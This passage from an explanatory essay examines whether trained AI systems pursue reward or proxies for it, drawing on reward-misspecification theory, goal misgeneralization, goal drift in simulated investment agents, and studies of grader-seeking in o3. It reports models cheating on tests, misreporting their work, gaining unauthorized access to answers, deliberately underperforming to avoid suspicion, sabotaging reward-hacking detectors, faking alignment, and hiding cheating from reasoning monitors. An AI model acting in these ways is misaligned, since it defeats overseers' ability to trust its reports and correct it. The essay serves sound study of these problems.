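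They suggest that people have some protection against this because they come to value their intermediate goals for their own sake. A Christian who loses her faith may still want to help the poor, even if she first did so to follow God's word. Turning means into ends can therefore make a person's values more stable as well as less predictable. Herd and colleagues do not choose between the two designs. They add that predicting every consequence may be too slow, and that a system might need quick learned values to guide its thinking even if it checked its actions more fully.

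*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also uses money to explain intrinsification. Its authors argue that money accompanies other rewards so often that getting it becomes rewarding in itself. Similarly, an AI system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek a condition for its own sake if that condition often accompanies success. The authors describe this as the most speculative part of their work.

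The cited brain studies are also compatible with money having only learned value, which is all that reinforcement learning produced in the earlier coin example.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that goals can drift in this way only if agents keep adapting after training. They expect developers to keep updating AI systems because people want systems that improve. The condition makes sense for changes after release, but a system could also learn to treat a means as an end during training and keep that goal when training stops. Continued learning can also weaken learned values as well as create them.

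### Rewarding the means

A means can also become an end because the reward function treats it as one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- the common state, where the agent earns 0 per step
- the instrumental goal, where it earns −1
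- the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward, M

At each step the agent chooses "move" or "stay". In the common state, "move" takes it to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. It can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. This is roughly like a builder waiting months for a contract, spending a day on tedious paperwork and then collecting a large fee.

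Let ε be 0.01 and M be 20. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible.

The value of a state, V*, is the sum of the rewards that follow under the best policy, after subtracting that policy's average reward of 0.19 from each. If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 0.19 ≈ 19.8. The instrumental goal comes one step earlier and has a reward of −1, so its value is −1 − 0.19 + 19.8 ≈ 18.6. Its value is high despite its negative reward because it leads to the terminal goal.

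Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference, because neither changes which policy is best. With the numbers above, the mixture gives these results:

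| β | Proxy reward per step for always moving | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the policy with the higher proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no conflation) | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 (value only) | 0.38 | 18.6 | −1 |

The change happens when β is about 0.061. The proxy then gives a reward of only about 0.2 for a step at the instrumental goal, a hundredth of what it gives for the terminal goal. But the agent can collect the smaller reward on every step, and the larger one on only about one step in a hundred.

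According to the theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, a policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A more valuable end makes the mistake more dangerous because it raises the value of the means. If M is 30 instead of 20, a β of 0.05 is already enough for the policy to earn −1. Rarity also matters, because with ε at 0.01, no value of M would make a β much below 0.01 enough.

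Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in any environment where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states, and where other states have high value and are easy to revisit but give rewards well below average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment asks a patient to resist a compulsion, such as checking the locks, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. If the therapist's reward function rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by keeping the patient at one minute.

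The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more general result to later work. In the follow-up *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they acknowledge that most reported reward hacking has been harmless.

### How a reward function comes to include the means

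Developers sometimes deliberately reward progress toward a goal to speed up learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances and collect reward indefinitely. A safer bonus depends on the change in value between one state and the next, so the agent loses the bonus it gained if it returns to the earlier state. In the three-state example, this bonus would reward the agent for reaching the instrumental goal but not for staying there.

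People can also conflate reward and value without meaning to. Developers often train a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip containing more reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches some treasure. If neither clip shows the robot getting there, people will probably choose the one in which it gets closer, even though both contain the same reward. A reward function trained on such choices with the standard method will reward the robot for standing near the treasure.

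Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people score a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V*(s_T)

The standard method learns V* itself, apart from a constant, if people choose this way, each comparison covers a single step, and there is unlimited data. This is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, complete conflation leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

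One remedy is to include the last term when modelling people's choices, and to learn r and V* as separate functions. Another is to correct a faulty reward function afterwards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to do this. People compare the behaviour produced by a human-written reward function with that of a reference policy, and the method uses their answers mainly to lower rewards that were too high. This could remove the reward for waiting at the instrumental goal, but only if the people comparing clips can tell that waiting is pointless.

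These are all cases of reward misspecification. The agent that stays at the instrumental goal is doing what its reward function rewards, so the confusion between means and end is in the reward function. Inner misalignment would require an agent that stayed there despite being trained on the true reward, which subtracts 1 for each step it stays. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a network will turn a means into an end by itself. The situation it describes is closer to natural selection building brains that find food rewarding than to a person coming to love money.

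### Stuck on a ladder

The best-known experimental example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a network to predict which of two clips, each under two seconds long, was better, and used its output to reward an agent playing a video game. Normally they kept training the reward network on new clips as the agent learned. In one test, they froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

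In three of the nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agents did much worse. The reward network's output rose while the real score collapsed. To finish the level in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game fits their two properties, since the agent can finish the level only once but can stand on the top rung indefinitely. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that the learned reward is high in a video of the agent as it moves up the ladder.

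It is less clear that the reward came from people's foresight. In most of the experiments, a program chose between clips by comparing their real game scores, so it gave no credit for a promising position. Human feedback worked badly in Montezuma's Revenge, so the frozen network, which came from a successful run, probably learned from the program's choices. Some networks also learned from a rule that automatically ranked clips of an expert's play higher, which could have made climbing look good whether or not it scored. The agent was still collecting reward for a means, but perhaps not for the reason in the theory.

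The human feedback in the same study provides better evidence for the theory. The people comparing clips preferred those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, perhaps hoping to encourage this. But Ibarz and colleagues found that their choices created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

Reward hacking persisted only when the reward network was frozen. When the network kept training, people or the program could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common, which lowered the reward for it and corrected the misplaced goal.

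### A fund that seeks profit for a while

Unlike the agent on the ladder, which never had the right goal, an agent might start with the right goal and lose it while pursuing a means. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Technical Report*. Their agents were language models that managed a simulated investment fund by calling software tools, for example to buy and sell shares. In the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the text a model reads, the researchers told each agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio.

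The prompt also told the agent to maximize profit first, as a temporary step towards that goal, for example until the fund's assets passed $5 billion. The researchers decided in advance when the fund would reach its target, and the agent had to check the figures to notice that it had. By then, the agent held more than 95% of its portfolio in stocks chosen for profit. It then had ten more quarters to manage the fund for low emissions.

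The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent had pursued low emissions from the start. They measured active drift as the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks. If it put in 80% in the comparison run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much more of the portfolio the agent still held in the old, profitable stocks at the end. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

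Arike and colleagues also tried to push agents off their goals by other means, such as emails from dissatisfied investors. With a plain system prompt and no temporary goal, agents told to cut emissions showed active drift of 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to make money showed 0.51 to 0.93. Since the agents told to make money drifted more, the drift was not simply towards profit. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift, and the researchers used forceful prompts in all the tests with a temporary goal.

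Three of the four models still drifted in those tests, and they drifted more the longer they had spent pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini, a small model from the AI company OpenAI, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no active drift in any of 240 runs, with or without the added pressure. If the runs were independent, this would suggest an active drift rate below about 1.25% under these conditions. Even after 64 quarters, it showed only slight drift through inaction, and only in the hardest tests. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they already held than at buying the right ones, although they had been instructed to sell high-emission stocks.

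The amount of text that follows an agent's instructions explains little of its drift by itself. When the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, the instructions were just as far back, but drift was much lower in nearly every case.

Language models also tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and after a long profit phase that text is full of examples of buying for profit. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and kept the messages it had been answering. The more random replies they included, the more the agents failed to do their job afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive", but it favours copying over distance as an explanation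 for the drift.

The researchers also had models continue each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed active drift for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but a later study found much larger effects of this kind.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

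*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiments with newer models, mostly from 2025. When the agents were under pressure but had no temporary goal, all the newer models kept to their assigned goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its assigned goal, and gave its full record to newer models along with the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Model versions that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

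For the test with a temporary goal, the researchers swapped the two goals, so that profit was the ultimate goal and cutting emissions was the temporary step. An agent that drifted in this test kept low-emission stocks when it should have been making money, so a special attraction to money can't explain the result. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters cutting emissions and then managed the fund for ten more before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters.

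Most of the others recognized that they should now seek profit and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told agents to use the whole budget, including what they already held. Some of it may be confusion, though. In a related test without a temporary goal, GPT-5-mini avoided drift entirely only when the prompt stated this requirement explicitly.

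A model's own record can have the same effect. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

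The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which agents had to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to prioritize by medical need. Most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, possibly because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The models may also have had their own preferences about how to treat patients.

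### Whether drift in one conversation is intrinsification

Arike and colleagues describe their test with a temporary goal as a way to study early signs of intrinsification. The test resembles intrinsification because the agent starts seeking profit as a means and may then fail to stop. But the experiment doesn't change the model's weights. In a new conversation with the original instructions, the agent would have no record of its earlier profit-seeking to copy.

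One could reply that a goal doesn't have to be in the weights. These agents got their goal from text, so if later text outweighs it, their goal has changed. The change could last if the agent keeps it in its notes. In the experiment with a temporary goal and added pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal other than its assigned one when the researchers asked what it was pursuing, and some of those answers combined the two goals.

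Even so, most of the evidence looks more like habit than a new desire. Agents that copied random strings did not come to want random strings. Many of the newer models knew what they were supposed to do and bought the right stocks, but did not sell the old ones. In the earlier example of the man who counts his coins every night, the test was whether he would find another way to get money if someone blocked his routine. Neither study included a comparable test. Until one does, "drift" is a better word for these results than "intrinsification".

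The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the record is the cause, she can shorten it, restate the goal when the task changes, or give the work to a fresh copy of the model with a clean summary. None of this would help if the model had acquired profit as a goal during training, because every copy would have that goal.

To test whether training can make a model treat a means as an end, a researcher could use reinforcement learning to train a model on many tasks in which making money was a useful step, while rewarding only the final result. She would then give the model a task in a new conversation where money was useless but could be made in unfamiliar ways. If the model still pursued money, the tendency would be in its weights. Further training on tasks in which money never helped could then show whether this was a learned value, which should fade, or a goal that the model would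 try to keep.

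## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

The comparisons with evolution, money and learning within one lifetime lead to different predictions about AI. If training works like evolution, a system should pursue many narrow things that went along with a good score, much as people want food and company, but not the score itself. The money comparison suggests that the system will pursue some cue or resource that regularly came before reward, even where that cue or resource is useless. If training works like learning within one lifetime, the system should end up with a mixture of goals that someone could roughly predict from what earned it reward.

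These three expectations overlap a lot, and an agent that keeps collecting keys it can't use would fit all of them. They differ most on whether an AI system would pursue reward itself. Few people try to spread their genes, so on the evolution comparison, an AI system that tried to get high scores from whatever grades it would be surprising. On the lifetime comparison, such a system would resemble a person who has tried a drug and come to want it.

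### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

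An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have wanted to reach the wall rather than to move right, since both goals fit this behaviour. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But their training method also uses a "critic", which predicts future reward and helps to train the part of the system that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two parts had learned different proxies, so it isn't clear that the agent had a single goal.

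Another of their experiments, Keys and Chests, is closer to the money comparison. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for more keys always helped. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

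The agent's behavior closely resembles a miser's, but we can't tell which kind of miser, because the agent did not learn during the test and so had no chance to stop pursuing keys that opened nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it came to pursue keys because they gave it more frequent feedback than chests did.

More varied training largely fixed the CoinRun failure. Agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Some proxies persist through more variation. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around it in training.

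These were small networks that learned one game from scratch, so large language models may make different mistakes.

### Cheating on graded tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a language model could score highly by doing something the designers did not intend. Every model they tested cheated in this way at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most and Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased the cheating, while letting them reason for longer had only a weak effect.

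Cheating doesn't show that a model is pursuing a high score. *Why do models task game* mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, which sometimes misrepresents the work it has done. Its written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more also tended to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. A general habit of bluffing may explain this, or the models' developers may have had other priorities. Bluffing can earn reward even if the model never thinks about reward, so a habit of it would be the kind of narrow proxy that the evolution analogy predicts.

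In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do these things. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent.

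A model whose only goal was to pass tests would have no reason to help a malicious user. Most likely, the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and came to act like the sort of character who cheats. The researchers tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. A child who learns to bluff in a card game doesn't usually become a liar, because she knows that the game allows bluffing. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it understands the behaviour that was rewarded, which has no parallel in natural selection.

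It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on a version of its model o3 and found no such misconduct. But that version had rarely succeeded in cheating during the stage of training OpenAI examined, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's test was part of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a larger study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Models such as o3 write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The researchers looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond what the scenario mentioned. They call this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves in it.

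Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning that took place before any safety training. The share of answers in which the model recognized that it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In another scenario, the model had to send a safety board a copy of some answers it had given in private, and it considered which version would "maximize final reward".

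But the model's overall rate of misaligned actions changed little. A model can think about its grader and then act for some other reason, or follow the grader's wishes without writing about them. To find out whether thoughts about grading affect what a model does, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this for four versions of o3 saved at different points in the same training. They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models often suspect that such a statement is a test. Instead, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, for example, the automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second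 copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what someone else likes. If they mentioned only that the grader liked double quotation marks, a model might use those marks on the assumption that its users liked them too.

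The researchers repeated this for three points of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

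They then used the same method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The figures show how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
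|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the big change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. Whether it behaved honestly depended heavily on what it thought would earn a good grade. The pattern was similar in the scenario about falsifying records.

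This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a large model aim at its grade. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late version had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the result. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but a model trained to please users still seemed to slightly favour the grader in three of four tests.

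The same method gave larger gaps for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that this matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had adopted cheating.

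Newer models from more than one company show signs of the same thing. In tests by the research organization METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests it had earned some of its reward by paying attention to the grader.

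Early humans couldn't aim at fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas these models already understand grading when reinforcement learning begins. A model also gets a score for nearly everything it does during this training, and thinking about the grader helps in almost every task.

### When training punishes the reasoning

Penalizing a model whenever it writes about cheating may not reduce the cheating. Google accidentally did something similar in a small training run, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the answers increased by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

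If total cheating also rose by 26%, silent cases rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 cases of cheating at the start. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably taught it not to mention cheating. Developers who rely on written reasoning could easily mistake fewer mentions of cheating for an improvement.

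The run was not part of any model that Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to encourage sabotage. The attempts to game grading show that this behaviour can appear in a leading model's training even when its developers are looking for it, though they don't show what the model pursues in general.

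### Wanting reward, reinforcement or deployment

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness" for whatever makes a pattern of thinking survive training and influence how the finished AI system behaves. A good score leads to reinforcement, which leads to influence over the deployed system. An AI system that "aims at the grade" could be pursuing any of these three for its own sake.

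A system that seeks reward on the episode tries to get a high score on its current task. An episode here means a set of actions that share one reward. If such a system found a bug that let it set its own score, it would use the bug even if developers were certain to notice afterwards.

A system could instead want each action to receive strong reinforcement. In basic reinforcement learning, the reinforcement for an action at time t depends on its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

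Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose that γ is 1 and a task has three steps. If the only reward is 1 at the end, every action has a return of 1, and a system that wants return behaves just like one that wants reward on the episode. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the first action has a return of 2 and the others have a return of 1, because the first reward doesn't count toward the return of later actions. Redwood thinks a system that cares only about the return of its current action might be less likely to seize power, because doing so in one action would be nearly impossible. But the system might still cooperate with itself across actions.

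A third possibility is a system that wants to be the one developers use after training. It would give up reward if a high score might lead developers to reject it. Such a system is the closest AI counterpart to a person who wants above all to spread their genes. It differs from a schemer, which wants influence to achieve something else later.

Redwood proposes an "honest test" to tell some of these apart. Developers would truthfully offer a system full control of its own weights and training inside a sealed environment, and see what it did. In theory, the different types would respond like this:

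| What the system wants | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Return on the current action | Usually the same, if the only reward comes at the end |
| To be deployed | Behaves well, so that developers keep it |
| Long-term power or some other distant goal | Behaves well, for the same reason |
| To do what its developers intend | Behaves well |

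A system that fails the test is clearly misaligned, but one that passes could be any of the last three. The test also works only if the system believes the offer. The late version of o3 would be hard to test this way, because almost any mention of reward leads it to reason at length about the scenario's real purpose and what the scenario's designers want it to think.

Redwood's main worry is that if developers keep retraining until a system passes their tests, they may remove the systems that openly grab reward and end up with schemers or systems that want to be deployed. Both are harder to detect. This is a theoretical argument, and no experiment has shown that a current model fits any of these types neatly. Redwood expects real systems to have mixed motives. It also allows for a "kludge", a collection of ordinary drives that together happen to earn a high score. Most people's motives relate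 to evolutionary fitness in the same way.

### How well aligned current models are

The o3 results come from versions that had not yet received safety training. In the scenario about falsifying records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the late version to 0.7% in the one OpenAI released, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But in a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly, metagaming hardly fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI says the improvement in the records scenario could mean either that the model learned better motives or that it stopped writing about grading.

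Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would find it a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would have after ideal reflection. His colleague Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that, in Anthropic's tests of AI agents, serious misbehaviour by its models fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there.

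Neither Leike nor Hubinger thinks this settles the matter. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what current models produce. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. He also worries about training that directly rewards gaining resources or power, and about misaligned models that help design their successors.

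Their assessments are compatible with the experiments on o3, because Hubinger and Leike describe how finished models usually behave, while the experiments examine why an unfinished model behaved well or badly. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check its work will look well aligned for as long as people can check that work, and Hubinger and Leike both expect checking to become harder.

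### How the predictions did

| Comparison | Results that fit | Results that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution: narrow proxies and no interest in the training objective | Running right in CoinRun; bluffing without any plan to deceive | Late o3 following the grader against its developers |
| Money: attachment to something that came before reward | Collecting useless keys | No clear failure, but no test of whether the attachment would last |
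| One lifetime: a mixture tied to what earned reward | More grader-following after more reinforcement learning; different results when cheating was allowed | Cheating that spread to unrewarded sabotage |

The evolution analogy predicted the behavior of small agents better than that of large models. It correctly predicts that a system trained on one goal can come to pursue another, but it gave no reason to expect models to pursue the reward itself. Anyone who relied on it alone would have looked for strange goals and might have missed this more obvious danger.

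Keys and Chests is the one good match for the money comparison. The goal drift in the simulated investment funds is a weaker match, because it looked more like habit than a new desire. Signs of a grader are also cues that regularly come before reward, and versions of o3 sometimes searched their surroundings for a grading program. But looking for the grader is useful during training, so the searches don't show that these models value signs of a grader for their own sake.

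The analogy with learning within one lifetime fits the large models best, partly because it predicts less. Almost any mixture of motives can look natural once we know the training history. Turner's version did make one risky prediction, that reward would not usually become the goal. The o3 results count against that prediction for models that already understand what reward is, as Turner has partly conceded. The spread from cheating to sabotage is also hard to predict from the rewards without knowing what the model had read about people who cheat.

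All of these scores depend on inferring goals from behaviour. The late version of o3 may want a good grade for its own sake or to avoid retraining, and Højmark and colleagues say their method can't separate the two. Redwood mentions that a model might instead see itself as a helpful assistant but have come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. The documents about users' preferences should have corrected that belief, though a model may not fully believe the documents.

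Removing the grader may not reveal whether a model cares about the task or only about pleasing the grader. The test is like making money useless to see whether a miser wants it for its own sake. A model that has learned to act as if it might always be in training would keep trying to please the absent grader, so its good behaviour would look the same as that of a model that cared about the task.
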